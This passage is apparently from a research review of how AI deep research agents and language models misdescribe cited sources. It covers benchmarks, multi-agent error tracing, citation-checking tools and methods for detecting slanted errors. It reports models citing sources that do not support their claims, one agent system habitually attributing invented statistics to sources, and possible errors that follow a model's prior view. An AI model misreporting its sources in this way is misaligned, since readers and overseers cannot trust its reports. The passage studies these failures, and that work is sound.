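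The verdicts behind these percentages are only moderately reliable. When two people checked 100 of the support judgments by hand, their answers correlated with the judge's at 0.62. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also report the share of relevant statements that none of the listed sources supports, which ranges from 12.5% to 97.5%. Those figures need more caution because, for GPT-5 Deep Research and You.com's ARI, the share of unsupported statements and the share of relevant statements add up to exactly 100%, and nothing in the definitions explains why they should.

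The last column of the table covers 168 questions on disputed topics from ProCon, a website that sets out both sides of public debates. The judge labelled each statement in an answer as for, against or neutral, and an answer counted as one-sided unless it contained at least one statement on each side. Even by this lenient standard, all but two of the products gave one-sided answers to more than half of the questions. The wording of the questions probably contributed. For example, one asks why alternative energy cannot effectively replace fossil fuels, and a list of reasons is a natural reply. The result therefore doesn't show how one-sided the answers to neutral questions would be. One-sidedness is also a separate fault from misdescription. You.com's ARI always gave both sides, but only 39% of its citations were accurate.

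### Medicine and science

SourceCheckup (Wu et al., *Nature Communications*, 2025) tested medical answers from seven models. According to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), between 50% and 90% of the responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. The first figure is higher partly because a response counts as not fully supported if even one of its statements lacks support. If each response had five statements and errors were independent, a 30% rate per statement would leave 83% of responses with at least one unsupported statement. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, concludes from SourceCheckup that valid links did not guarantee a fully supported answer, even for models with retrieval. It adds that a source can support a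 claim and still be unsuitable for the reader's purpose because the study is too old, too weak or about the wrong patients.

OpenScholar, a model built for literature reviews, searches a large collection of open-access papers and writes from the passages it finds. Nature Asia's *Computer science* (2026), a press release on the *Nature* paper about it, reports that GPT-4o "hallucinated citations around 78–90% of the time", while OpenScholar's citation accuracy was similar to that of human experts. The GPT-4o figure does not isolate misdescriptions of real sources, because the press release does not separate irrelevant citations from invented ones. Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026), from the institute behind OpenScholar, criticizes general-purpose systems for both. The OpenScholar result is more useful because it suggests that a system built to retrieve papers can cite about as well as specialists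 do.

Search helped in physics too. *MagTrace* (2026) tested what models write about the magnetic order of materials (how their atoms' magnetic moments line up). The model worked from memory, with a single search, or as a full agent with many searches. In the table, "citation integrity" means that the cited papers exist, are eligible and support the claim.

| | From memory | Single search | Full agent |
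|---|---|---|---|
| Citation integrity (0 to 1) | 0.425 | 0.812 | 0.867 |
| Abstracts that contradict the claim | 21 of 122 (17%) | 65 of 1,274 (5%) | 36 of 550 (7%) |

Most of the abstracts cited after a search supported the claim. Of the rest, more failed to address the claim than contradicted it.

*OpenBioRQ* (2026), a set of unsolved biomedical research questions, used a finer scale. Two judges, GLM-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.7, read the title and abstract of each cited paper and rated how well it supported the claim it was cited for.

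| Model | Real citations | Full support | Partial support | No support | No support, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 3,342 | 41.2% | 45.8% | 13.1% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3.6 | 1,210 | 29.8% | 49.9% | 20.2% | 13.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 97 | 4.1% | 39.2% | 56.7% | 64.9% |

Across all three models, one judge found that 15.9% of the real citations gave no support to the claim, and the other found 10.6%. Almost half of the citations supported only part of the claim. A judge limited to yes or no would have had to count each of these as either supporting the claim or not, and much of the difference between published error rates may come from how such partial cases are counted.

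*DRACO* (2026) often comes up in discussions of citation quality, but it doesn't measure how often models misdescribe their sources. It consists of 100 difficult tasks based on real requests to Perplexity's deep research product. Scores for citation quality ranged from 42.1% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 64.6% for Perplexity's own system, but the scoring guide rewards reports for citing primary documents and does not check every claim against its source. Scores also depended heavily on the judge. Perplexity's best overall score was 75.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and 50.4% with GPT-5.2, although the same system came first under every judge. Perplexity built the benchmark, which is a reason to be wary of the ranking, but its researchers also sent back tasks on which their system scored above 90%, which would have worked against it.

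*LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2025) counted errors per report. On tasks that required gathering information widely, reports by GPT-5 with web search averaged 13.3 unsupported-claim errors, and those by Grok-4's deep research mode averaged 33.4. On market analyses, the averages rose to 43.8 and 61.5. Dead and irrelevant links were much less common. These counts cannot be converted into rates without the number of citations in each report. The counting rule is also strict. If a claim cites five sources and three do not support it, that counts as three errors, even if the other two do support it.

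### Are models worse than human authors?

In medical papers written by humans, about 16.9% of quotations are inaccurate. In the test by Onweller and colleagues, the cited page did not support between 23% and 61% of the commercial models' claims. The two measurements differ too much to show that models are up to four times worse than humans.

The human studies are about journal articles, which stay the same after publication. Deep research agents mostly cite web pages, which may change, block automated visitors or hide some of their text from the software that fetches them. A judge may then find no support on a page that supported the claim when the agent read it. The scoring rules also differ, since medical raters separate minor errors from major ones, whereas most model judges only answer yes or no.

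Mistakes by the judge could account for part of the gap. Suppose 17% of a model's citations are wrong, and the judge catches 85% of the wrong ones but also rejects 15% of the right ones. It would then report an error rate of 27%. That is above the 23% for Claude Opus 4.5, so the best model in the test could be about as accurate as a human author. Judge error of this size cannot explain the 61% for GPT-5 Mini.

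The two scientific benchmarks are the most comparable to the human studies because they count citations to research papers. In *OpenBioRQ*, 11% to 16% of citations to real papers gave no support to the claim, while in medicine 8.0% of human authors' quotations had a major error. In *MagTrace*, 5% to 7% of the abstracts cited after a search contradicted the claim, and a larger share did not address it. The judges in both benchmarks saw only abstracts, so they may have rejected some citations that the full text supports and accepted others that it undermines. On this evidence, models with search probably make serious errors at least as often as human authors, and some products make them much more often.

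### A claim first, a source afterwards

Several causes of misdescription don't involve any tendency to favour one side. For example, a model may write a claim from what it learned in training and then cite whichever available source looks suitable. The claim may be true, but it did not come from that source. Other errors may lean one way, such as overgeneralised summaries and cases where the model's prior knowledge overrides a source.

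Van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked inside a model that used retrieval. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* summarises their result as showing that whether the model attaches a citation is separate from whether its statement came from the cited passage. A citation therefore does not prove that the model used the passage. Their result does not show how often models cite passages they did not use.

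Evidence from the outputs supports the same explanation. *MagTrace* found the most contradicted claims when the model worked from memory (17%, compared with 5% after a single search). *OpenBioRQ* detected no association between citing a paper that did not support the claim and whether the answer was otherwise well grounded. The researchers conclude that the errors come from linking claims to sources rather than from reasoning, though they concede that failing to find an association does not prove independence.

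The audit by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also contains many cases like statement 2 in the melatonin example. For Perplexity's search engine, 51% of citations were inaccurate, but only 32% of relevant statements had no support in any listed source. These percentages have different denominators, so they can't be subtracted, but they fit the researchers' observation that products often cite an irrelevant source when a supporting one is on the list.

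### Partial reading, merged sources and second-hand notes

An agent that has read only a sleep trial's abstract may write that melatonin works in older adults, when the full paper limits the result to people with insomnia. An agent that has read two trials may combine one trial's nine-minute improvement with the other's 412 participants. An agent writing from another agent's notes cannot restore a condition the notes left out.

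The third case matters because many deep research systems divide the work among several agents. One searches and condenses the results, another writes notes on them, and an *orchestrator* directs the other agents and assembles the final report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, compare this to a game of telephone. They recorded what each agent in three leading open-source systems received and wrote while answering 20 research questions. A judge, GPT-5 mini, checked samples of each agent's sentences against that agent's inputs. This shows which agent introduced an error, because an agent that only repeats a mistake from its inputs passes the test.

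The judge looked for four faults. One was *hallucination*, meaning a sentence that the agent's inputs do not support. The other three concerned citations: the agent relied on material that had no citation, gave no citation itself, or cited only some of the sources it needed. For snippets copied word for word from a page, the judge checked only whether they had lost necessary context.

| What the agent wrote | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
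|---|---|---|---|
| Snippets copied from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Summary of one page | – | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summary of all pages from a search | 62.0% | – | – |
| Researcher's notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Chapters of the report | – | 61.6% | – |
| Orchestrator's text | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

The clearest pattern is that errors rise when a model summarises several pages instead of one. Agents that condensed a single page made mistakes in 1% to 15% of the sampled outputs, while the AI-Q agent that summarised all the results of a search made them in 62%. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4 Turbo eight set questions about journal articles on microphysics in weather models, and its answers matched human-checked ones 86% to 98% of the time. Reading a document to answer a fixed question seems to be much easier than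 combining documents.

The model's strength also matters. MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit both summarized single pages, but TrajectoryKit used a small open model throughout and made about 16 times as many mistakes. AI-Q's note-writer was also a small model, and 79% of its mistakes were hallucinations. Hirsch and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run the same system with different models, so they cannot separate the effect of the model from that of its position in the chain.

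The evidence on partial reading is weaker. Copied snippets lost necessary context in only 4% to 6% of cases, which suggests that extracts are fairly safe if the agent stays close to them. But an accurate snippet can still mislead if the paper qualifies it later. None of these studies compares reports written from abstracts with reports written from full texts. *OpenBioRQ* and *MagTrace* also could not have caught many errors from partial reading, because a judge that reads only the abstract would miss the same things as an agent that reads only the abstract.

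Hirsch and colleagues then traced errors in the finished reports back to where they began. Citations supported 58.7% of the claims that needed them in AI-Q's reports, 28.5% in MS-Agent's and 7.1% in TrajectoryKit's. AI-Q's note-writer made mistakes more than twice as often as its orchestrator, but 84.7% of the errors in the reports began with the orchestrator and 14.8% with the note-writer. One reason is that many bad notes never reach the report.

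The tracing method also contributes to this result. It works backward from the finished report and stops at the first faulty step it reaches, so if a note-writer misread a page and the orchestrator then dropped the citation, it counts the error only against the orchestrator. The 84.7% is therefore better evidence of where to look first than of how much harm the handovers do. Some errors did pass through the whole chain. In one pattern the researchers describe, a searcher invented a claim and later agents copied it unchanged.

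Most of the errors in AI-Q's reports were missing or incomplete citations. Hallucinations made up about 31% of its errors, compared with roughly 11% in MS-Agent and 95% in TrajectoryKit. Multiplying these shares by the share of claims without proper support gives rough hallucination rates of 13% for AI-Q, 8% for MS-Agent and 88% for TrajectoryKit. MS-Agent's citations were much worse than AI-Q's, but on this estimate it hallucinated slightly less. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited another agent's internal notes, which a reader cannot look up. More seriously, TrajectoryKit habitually attributed precise, invented statistics to its sources.

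Two small changes to AI-Q improved its citations. One gave the orchestrator snippets from the original pages instead of the notes, and the other kept the notes but told it not to use information without a citation. On 50 questions, each change raised the share of properly supported claims from about 64.5% to just under 70%. The standard errors are 3 to 4 points, so that gain could be partly luck. Citation precision, which covers only the citations a report gives, rose from 87.6% to 94.1% with the snippets and to 91.0% with the instruction. Replacing the notes improved precision more, as one would expect if notes lose detail.

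A person checking the sources would have to make the same judgments. Annotators who classified 50 AI-Q sentences agreed with each other fairly well (kappa of 0.71), and the automated method matched their final verdict 76% of the time.

### Does more searching make citations worse?

Onweller and colleagues also tested whether agents cite less accurately when they search more. They varied the maximum number of *tool calls*, the individual requests to search or open a page, for two models. Links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout, but the share of supported claims fell:

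| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The paper's headline figure, an average drop of about 42%, is the mean of a 62-point fall for GPT-5.4 and a 22-point fall for Opus 4.6, so it describes neither model well. The researchers attribute the drop to information overload, in which the agent loses track of which fact came from which page as it collects more pages. They see support for this in their main benchmark, where GPT-5 Mini produced the most citations and had the lowest accuracy of the commercial models. Wang and colleagues describe a related problem. A few hundred web pages can exceed the amount of text a model can process at once, and a system that compresses them poorly will drop important evidence.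 However, they use this to explain why reports leave things out, not why reports misdescribe their sources.

The GPT-5.4 results fit the overload explanation poorly. More than half of the fall in support came between 2 and 10 calls, when the agent could have opened only a few pages. Between 10 and 100 calls, where overload should have built up, support fell by only 9 points. Support for Opus 4.6 declined more steadily, as expected if overload were the cause.

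A simpler possibility is that the reports themselves changed. An agent with two calls can write only a short answer with a few easy claims, while one with 50 can write pages of dates and percentages, each of which the judge may reject. The paper gives no sample sizes, but its percentages suggest some. GPT-5.4's 78.6% at two calls matches 11 supported claims out of 14, and all three of its scores at ten calls fit a sample of 98, though multiples of these numbers would fit too. If the smaller numbers are right, the report or reports at ten calls contained about seven times as many cited claims, so the comparison mixes the effect of reading more with the effect of writing more.

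With samples that small, chance could also shift the scores a lot. If GPT-5.4 started at 11 out of 14, its true starting rate could be anywhere from about 52% to 92%. The scores for Opus 4.6 are consistent with samples of a few dozen claims at most of the settings, and with samples of that size, chance could produce much of its decline after ten calls. Chance would be unlikely to produce GPT-5.4's fall from 46% to 17%.

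Other results don't show that more searching makes citations less accurate in general. In the main benchmark, the commercial models made between 73 and 211 tool calls, and GPT-5.4 scored 47.7%, higher than in any run of the experiment with a limit of ten calls or more. In *MagTrace*, the full agent had slightly better citation integrity than a single search, although slightly more of its cited abstracts contradicted the claim. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found that GPT-5's citations were far more accurate in deep research mode than in ordinary search. To test overload directly, researchers could give a model a fixed list of claims to source and vary only the number of other documents in front of it.

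## How are misdescriptions detected?

To test a citing claim, a checker (a person, a program or both) confirms that the cited work exists, obtains its full text and splits the claim into separate propositions. The checker then finds the passages that bear on each proposition and labels the proposition supported, partly supported, unsupported or contradicted. The error rates for deep research agents come from judge models that followed a shortened version of this procedure, so the procedure's weaknesses also affect those rates.

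Suppose the sleep review says, "Melatonin deserves wider use, because in a trial of 412 people it helped older adults fall asleep nine minutes sooner, caused no side effects and kept working for years (Okafor and Lind, 2016)." This time the trial is real and the checker has the full text. "Melatonin deserves wider use" is the reviewer's opinion, which no trial could report, so the checker sets it aside. That leaves four propositions:

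| Proposition | What the trial reports | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The trial had 412 participants | 412 participants | Supported |
| Older adults fell asleep nine minutes sooner | Nine minutes, but every participant had insomnia | Partly supported |
| Melatonin caused no side effects | More headaches than with a placebo | Contradicted |
| The benefit lasted for years | The trial ended after 12 weeks | Unsupported |

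The checker then needs a rule for combining the four labels into one verdict. *Understanding before verifying* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) ranks the possible faults and gives the citation the most serious one that applies. It grades errors as major or minor, much as medical researchers do, except that it counts a wrong number as major. The melatonin sentence is partly accurate, but it counts as a major error because the trial contradicts one of its propositions. Rules like this make long sentences fail more often than short ones, because each extra proposition can be wrong.

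### Does the work exist?

Programs can do the first step by looking up the reference in databases. *CITECHECK* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that searches for the closest title and asks a language model to score, from 0 to 10, how well the reference matches the record it found. The tool classes references with high scores as correct, those with middling scores as corrupted and those with low scores as fabricated. It checks again when an identifier leads to a real paper with a different title.

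The test of the tool started with 982 real physics references. GPT-4o-mini corrupted the details of 300 and rewrote another 326 as papers that do not exist. The tool labelled 88.9% of the held-out references correctly. The conditions were favourable, since 85% of the original references led to arXiv, which is free and easy to search.

Ordinary documents are harder to check. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) ran five other tools on 104 references from three documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found 33 with problems, from wrong identifiers to works they could not trace.

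| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% |

The best tools missed almost none of the bad references, but they also flagged about half of the sound ones. HalRef flagged sound references slightly more often than bad ones (75% against 73%), so its flags did not help identify bad references in this sample. The sample may be an unfair test of HalRef, whose developer built it for papers in one conference's format. Badalova and Mayr attribute the tools' errors to mistakes in reading references from PDFs, gaps in the databases and incomplete records. The sample is small, and 26 of the 33 problem references came from a single document.

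A failed search does not prove that a work is invented. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) criticises existing detectors for giving a yes-or-no verdict with no category for unresolved cases.

None of these tools reads the cited work, so even a perfect one would pass the melatonin sentence.

### When the checker cannot read the source

Many cited papers are behind paywalls. A checker without access can skip the citation, rely on the abstract, or look for evidence elsewhere. *BibAgent* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) looks for evidence elsewhere. It sorts references into those with full text, those with only a catalogue record, and those it cannot trace, and handles the first two groups differently.

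For a paywalled source, BibAgent collects open-access papers that cite it and extracts what each one attributes to the source. It groups these statements by topic and summarizes each group in one statement. Each group gets a score of +1 if its summary supports the citing claim, −1 if it contradicts the claim and 0 otherwise. Groups get more weight if they come from papers with many citations or from journals with a high impact factor. BibAgent labels the citation as supported if the weighted total is above 0.3, as a misdescription if it is below −0.3, and as undecided if it is in between. It also gives no verdict if it has fewer than six citing papers.

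Li and colleagues report large gains from this "evidence committee". Using GPT-5, the system scored 80.3% on paywalled sources, compared with 36.2% for GPT-5 with web search. On sources available in full, GPT-5 scored 92.1% when given the whole paper in one prompt and 98.8% inside BibAgent, which passes only the difficult cases to the large model.

These scores probably overstate how well BibAgent would do in practice. A language model wrote the test's 6,350 misdescriptions, and although experts checked them, invented errors may be more obvious than the ones authors make. The system also had three attempts at each case and passed if at least one gave both the right verdict and the right explanation. If the attempts were independent, a score of 80.3% could mean a success rate of only 42% per attempt. Every case was a misdescription, so the scores don't measure how often the system would wrongly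 flag an accurate citation.

The test also suited the committee because the sources were the most cited recent articles in leading journals. An obscure paper may not have six open-access papers that cite it, in which case BibAgent would not judge it.

More seriously, the committee relies only on what other authors say about a source, and they may have misdescribed it too. In Letrud and Hernes's study of the Hawthorne effect, 189 of the 277 articles that cited Franke and Kaul's critique used it as support for the effect, and only 17 rejected the effect. If the articles were weighted equally, a claim that Franke and Kaul confirmed the effect would score about 0.6, twice the score BibAgent requires to label a claim supported. The method is therefore least useful for detecting the most widespread errors, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it can reproduce collective misconceptions.

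### Finding the right passage

Many checking programs read only the abstract, even when they have access to the full text, because it is short and free. The melatonin trial's abstract would probably give the nine minutes and the 412 participants, but the headaches might appear only in a table. If so, a program that read only the abstract could not detect that the "no side effects" claim was false.

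A search of a cited paper's full text can miss relevant sentences. In *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications*, Sarol, Ming and colleagues (2024) built a public collection of 3,063 citations to 100 highly cited papers. Between them, five life-science students labelled the citations and marked the relevant sentences in the cited papers. A standard search program missed almost half of those sentences, even when it could return 20 candidates.

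Better search would solve only part of the problem. Sarol and colleagues measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only when a program catches most errors and most of its flags are right. On inaccurate citations, their best program scored 0.43 using sentences it found itself, and a version given the students' sentences scored 0.52. They left out citations whose evidence lay in tables, figures or supplementary files. They describe these citations as fairly common, so performance on real articles could be lower.

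He et al. think that much of the difficulty comes from the citing claim, which most programs use unchanged as the search query. This causes three problems. The claim may include material that the source was never meant to support, such as "melatonin deserves wider use". It may refer to the source by its authors' names ("Okafor and Lind showed that..."), which models sometimes fail to connect with the paper they are given. It may also combine several propositions, so that the search finds evidence for one and misses the others.

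Their solution is *claim normalisation*, in which GPT-5-mini rewrites the claim before the search begins. It keeps only the part the citation is meant to support, makes "The study" the subject, and joins the propositions with "and". The melatonin sentence would become something like "The study had 412 participants and found that melatonin helped older adults fall asleep nine minutes sooner and caused no side effects and kept working for years." GPT-5-mini then reads every sentence of the source and selects up to ten that are relevant to the rewritten claim. A separate classifier labels the citation as accurate, a minor error or a major error.

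He and colleagues tested this on 144 citations from library and information science. They report macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels, so that the many accurate citations don't dominate the result. All 18 models improved. The average score rose from 0.44 to 0.56 for the nine small classifiers trained on labelled examples, and from 0.47 to 0.56 for the nine language models without such training. The paper describes these gains as 12% and 10%, but those figures are percentage points, and the relative gains are nearer 27% and 20%.

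The results for the small classifiers also show where the gain came from:

| How the program obtained its evidence | Relevant sentences found | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract only | – | 0.444 |
| Keyword-based search with the original claim | 38% | 0.425 |
| Keyword-based search with the rewritten claim | 45% | 0.430 |
| GPT-5-mini with the original claim | 50% | 0.439 |
| GPT-5-mini with the rewritten claim | 64% | 0.551 |
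| Sentences chosen by human annotators | – | 0.550 |

Searching the full text with the original claim worked no better than reading the abstract. Searching with the rewritten claim and a capable search model worked as well as having people choose the sentences. The score was only 0.55 even with hand-picked evidence, so most of the remaining errors came from judging the evidence, as in the biomedical study.

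The method costs only about 1.2 cents per citation, or roughly a dollar for a review with 80 citations. But He and colleagues tested it in only one field and used only GPT-5-mini for the rewriting and the search. The first rewriting step can also hide errors, because it removes generalisations that the citing author has added, and overgeneralisation is one of the errors the classifier is supposed to find. If a writer turns "older adults with insomnia" into "everyone" and the rewriting removes "everyone" as the writer's own addition, the classifier cannot detect the error. The published scores do not show how often this happens.

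A simple checker that looks for a matching passage will approve a secondary quotation, because the statement does appear in the cited paper, even though it comes from an earlier source. In *Detecting Miscitation on the Scholarly Web through LLM-Augmented Text-Rich Graph Learning*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) follow the references onward and use a language model to check at each link whether the citing text matches the cited one. This takes a lot of computation, so they train a smaller model to imitate the language model's judgments.

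A person can also catch some mistakes if the program shows its evidence. *RefLens* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) quotes the source beside each verdict. The 35 people who tried it rated it highly for trust, but those ratings don't measure whether the verdicts were correct.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose a checker catches 80% of misdescriptions and wrongly flags 10% of sound citations. How often its flags are right depends on how many of the citations were wrong to begin with:

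| For 1,000 citations | If 20% are wrong | If 5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong citations | 200 | 50 |
| Wrong citations flagged | 160 | 40 |
| Sound citations flagged | 80 | 95 |
| Flags that are right | 160 of 240 (67%) | 40 of 135 (30%) |
| Errors among unflagged citations | 40 of 760 (5%) | 10 of 865 (1%) |

The checker is equally good in both columns, but it looks worse in the second because there are more sound citations to flag by mistake. In a field with careful authors, an editor who rejected papers because of these flags would usually be wrong. The flags are more useful for deciding which citations to check, since an editor would find 40 of the 50 errors by reading 135 citations instead of 1,000.

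The same calculation gives a worse result for tools that look for nonexistent works. In Badalova and Mayr's test, RefChecker caught 97% of the problem references but also flagged 51% of the sound ones. If one in 100 of a journal's references had a problem, only about 2% of RefChecker's flags would be right.

Mistaken verdicts also distort the overall error rate, as with the judge models. Here the checker would report rates of 24% and 13.5% when the true rates were 20% and 5%. If its own error rates are known, a simple formula corrects this:

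true error rate = (share flagged − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate)

For the second column this gives (13.5 − 10) ÷ (80 − 10), which is 5%.

The correction matters for a biomedical result that is likely to be widely quoted. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Detecting Citation Quotation Errors in Biomedical Literature*, Sarol, Schneider and Kilicoglu used Gemini 1.5 Pro to check 2,898 citations to the 100 most cited articles in an open-access library. The model labelled 981 of the citations (34%) as erroneous, including at least one citation to each of 98 articles.

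Before the large survey, Sarol and colleagues tested Gemini on the students' labelled citations between November 2024 and January 2025. In one version, Gemini received the citing paragraph and the whole source in a single prompt. In the other, a search program picked the five most relevant sentences from the source, and Gemini judged the citation from those. Both versions were right 69% of the time, but the second caught 113 of the 220 erroneous citations (51%) and the first only 55 (25%), so they used the second for the survey.

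An accuracy of 69% is only modestly better than the 61% or so that a program would have scored on a typical sample by approving every citation, since the students had labelled 61% of the full collection accurate. The two versions scored equally, but the second caught more errors and also wrongly flagged more sound citations. If the test sample had the usual share of errors, the first version wrongly flagged roughly 3% to 6% of sound citations and the second about 20%.

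Putting 51% and 20% into the formula turns the 34% into a true error rate of a little over 40%, with about two thirds of the flags correct. This estimate is sensitive to the false-flag rate. A rate of 15% would raise it to 52%, and one of 25% would lower it to 34%. The formula also assumes that the checker performs equally well on the new citations and misses all kinds of error equally often. The second assumption would be wrong if the checker overlooks exaggeration more often than understatement.

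The survey therefore gives little independent evidence that citation errors are more common than the 17% that Baethge and Jergas found. Its corrected rate is close to the 39% the students found in their own sample, which is to be expected because the checker was tested against their labels. That 39% is partly due to a broad definition of error. In 13.6% of the citations, the only fault was that the students could not tell what the author was citing from the source. Without these, the rate is 25.6%. The students' sample was also weighted towards articles that cited the same source several times.

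Gemini 1.5 Pro is an old model, and newer ones do better on some tests, but performance does not closely follow price or size. In He and colleagues' comparison, GPT-5-mini and the even cheaper GPT-5-nano both scored 0.69, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.36. GPT-5-mini may have had an advantage because it had also rewritten the claims and chosen the evidence.

### How good is the human standard?

All these scores measure agreement with human labels. If 15% of the labels were wrong, a perfect checker would score only 85%. The students who labelled the biomedical citations agreed poorly on the type of error, with a kappa of 0.31 even after practice. They later reviewed each other's work and settled some disagreements, which improved the final labels by an unknown amount. The three specialists who labelled He and colleagues' citations agreed much more closely, at 0.75. They were working in their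 own field and had revised their guidelines through several trial rounds.

Agreement does not guarantee accuracy either, because two people can overlook the same error. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested accuracy directly, using PhD-level specialists recruited to check claims in deep research reports. Each specialist proposed questions in areas where they had published as first author, then chose the three resulting reports they felt most confident about. A quarter of the claims they checked were hidden tests with known answers. One in five of these was a narrow, well-supported statement. The others were real sentences that the researchers had altered to include errors such as a misattributed citation, a reversed cause and effect, or a missing qualification. The specialists knew about the hidden tests and knew that their full payment depended on passing them.

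The specialists got 60.8% of the known answers right. Four fifths of the test claims were false, so someone who rejected every claim would have scored 80%, assuming that either form of rejection counted as correct. The specialists must therefore have accepted many of the planted errors. They missed 49% of the false claims if they approved every true one, and 24% if they rejected every true one.

The specialists' task was harder than checking a citation. They had to decide whether each claim was correct according to the wider literature, because a report can faithfully describe a source that is outdated or disputed. The 60.8% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how well people compare a sentence with a single paper, but it is still a reason not to treat one expert's verdict as the truth.

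Huang and colleagues propose a procedure called *Audit-then-Score*, which keeps the labels open to revision:

1. Experts give each claim an initial label and a written reason.
2. An AI agent checks the same claims. Where it disagrees with a label, it submits its own verdict and evidence.
3. An auditor compares the two arguments and keeps the stronger one.
4. The benchmark adopts any accepted changes, and only then do the researchers score the agent against it.

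The researchers repeated the cycle with increasingly capable agents and the experts as auditors. Accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 90.9%. They conclude that experts are better at auditing claims than at labelling them from scratch. This is plausible, because an auditor starts with the evidence already found and two arguments to compare. But each round also involved a better agent and another look at the same claims, so auditing may not account for all of the improvement.

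The procedure also produced a checker, DeepFactEval, which reads the whole report for context, searches for relevant documents and asks follow-up questions about each one. In the published version, Huang and colleagues report that it agreed with the finished benchmark on 83.4% of claims, 14.3 percentage points above the best earlier deep research system. That comparison may favour DeepFactEval somewhat, since AI agents helped to revise the labels used to score it. An audit also begins only when the agent disagrees with the label, so if an expert and the agent accept the same false claim, the benchmark records it as true.

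## How can a slant be told from random error?

Counting misdescriptions does not show whether they help one side of a dispute. Suppose a language model's *prior view*, the answer it gives before it is shown any sources or told what the user thinks, is that melatonin helps older adults sleep. A user then asks it for the strongest case against that conclusion. If the model's errors follow its prior view, they will make melatonin look better than the sources do, and the user will get a weaker case than the evidence allows. If the errors follow the assignment, they will make melatonin look worse. If they show no slant, the prior view and the assignment may have no influence, or their effects may cancel out.

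To test these predictions, a coder records whether each misdescription makes the target conclusion look stronger or weaker than the source does. An error that does either is a *signed error*. Because the comparison is with the source, an unfavourable sentence can still contain a favourable error. For example, if a trial found that melatonin did nothing and the model calls the trial "inconclusive", the error favours melatonin. An error in the number of patients may have no sign. *Slant* is a surplus of signed errors in one direction beyond the number that undirected error would produce, and the hard part is working out that number.

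### When half is the wrong expectation

Suppose coders find 40 signed errors, of which 28 favour melatonin. If each error were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this lopsided would occur in about 2% of samples (a two-sided p-value of 0.02). That looks like good evidence that the prior view determines which way the errors lean.

But the chances may not be even. Careless errors often blunt a finding, for instance by turning a clear result into a vague one. Suppose 80% of undirected errors do this and the other 20% exaggerate. Suppose also that 70% of the misdescribed papers oppose the conclusion, which is natural when a user has asked the model to attack it. Out of 100 undirected errors, we would then expect:

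| | Blunt the finding | Exaggerate the finding |
|---|---|---|
| 70 errors about opposing papers | 56, favouring the conclusion | 14, against it |
| 30 errors about supporting papers | 24, against the conclusion | 6, favouring it |

The expected share of favourable errors is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 62%. At that rate, about one sample in five would have 28 or more favourable errors out of 40, so the result is no longer surprising.

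In general, if *o* is the share of misdescribed papers that oppose the conclusion and *b* is the share of undirected errors that blunt a finding, then

expected share in favour = *o* × *b* + (1 − *o*) × (1 − *b*)

The expected share equals 50% only if *o* or *b* is exactly half, and it can be lower. If 80% of undirected errors were exaggerations, the expected share in the example would be 38%, and careless errors would look like attempts to follow the assignment. In Letrud and Hernes's study of the Hawthorne effect, every critique opposed the effect, so *o* was 1 and the expected share was *b*, which nobody had measured.

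Researchers can partly get around not knowing *b* by sorting the errors by the stance of the source. Here are two models that each made 28 favourable errors out of 40:

| | Errors about opposing papers that blunt | Errors about supporting papers that blunt | Favourable errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 26 of 28 (93%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 26 + 2 = 28 |
| Model B | 19 of 28 (68%) | 3 of 12 (25%) | 19 + 9 = 28 |

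Model A understates nearly all findings, whichever side that helps. Model B mostly understates the findings of papers that oppose melatonin and exaggerates those of papers that support it, a difference that chance would produce only about 2% of the time. The two models' totals are identical, but only Model B's errors give a reason to suspect a slant. The comparison is imperfect because some findings, such as "no effect", are harder to exaggerate than others.

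Research on statistical errors in psychology faced the same question. Bakker and Wicherts found that around 15% of articles had at least one result that switched between significant and insignificant when recalculated, and that these errors were often in line with the researchers' expectations, according to the abstract quoted by Gelman (2011) in *more bad news the misreporting of statistical results in psychology journals*. "Often" is hard to interpret without knowing how often careless errors would also have matched those expectations.

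In a larger study, *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015) used a program called statcheck to recalculate 258,105 results from eight journals. They found that errors big enough to change the conclusion were more common among results reported as significant than among those reported as nonsignificant, and they write that this could indicate a systematic bias. Careless slips should produce the opposite pattern if most results really are significant and the slips flip results equally often both ways, because the smaller, nonsignificant group would then contain the higher share of errors.

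### How many errors a study needs

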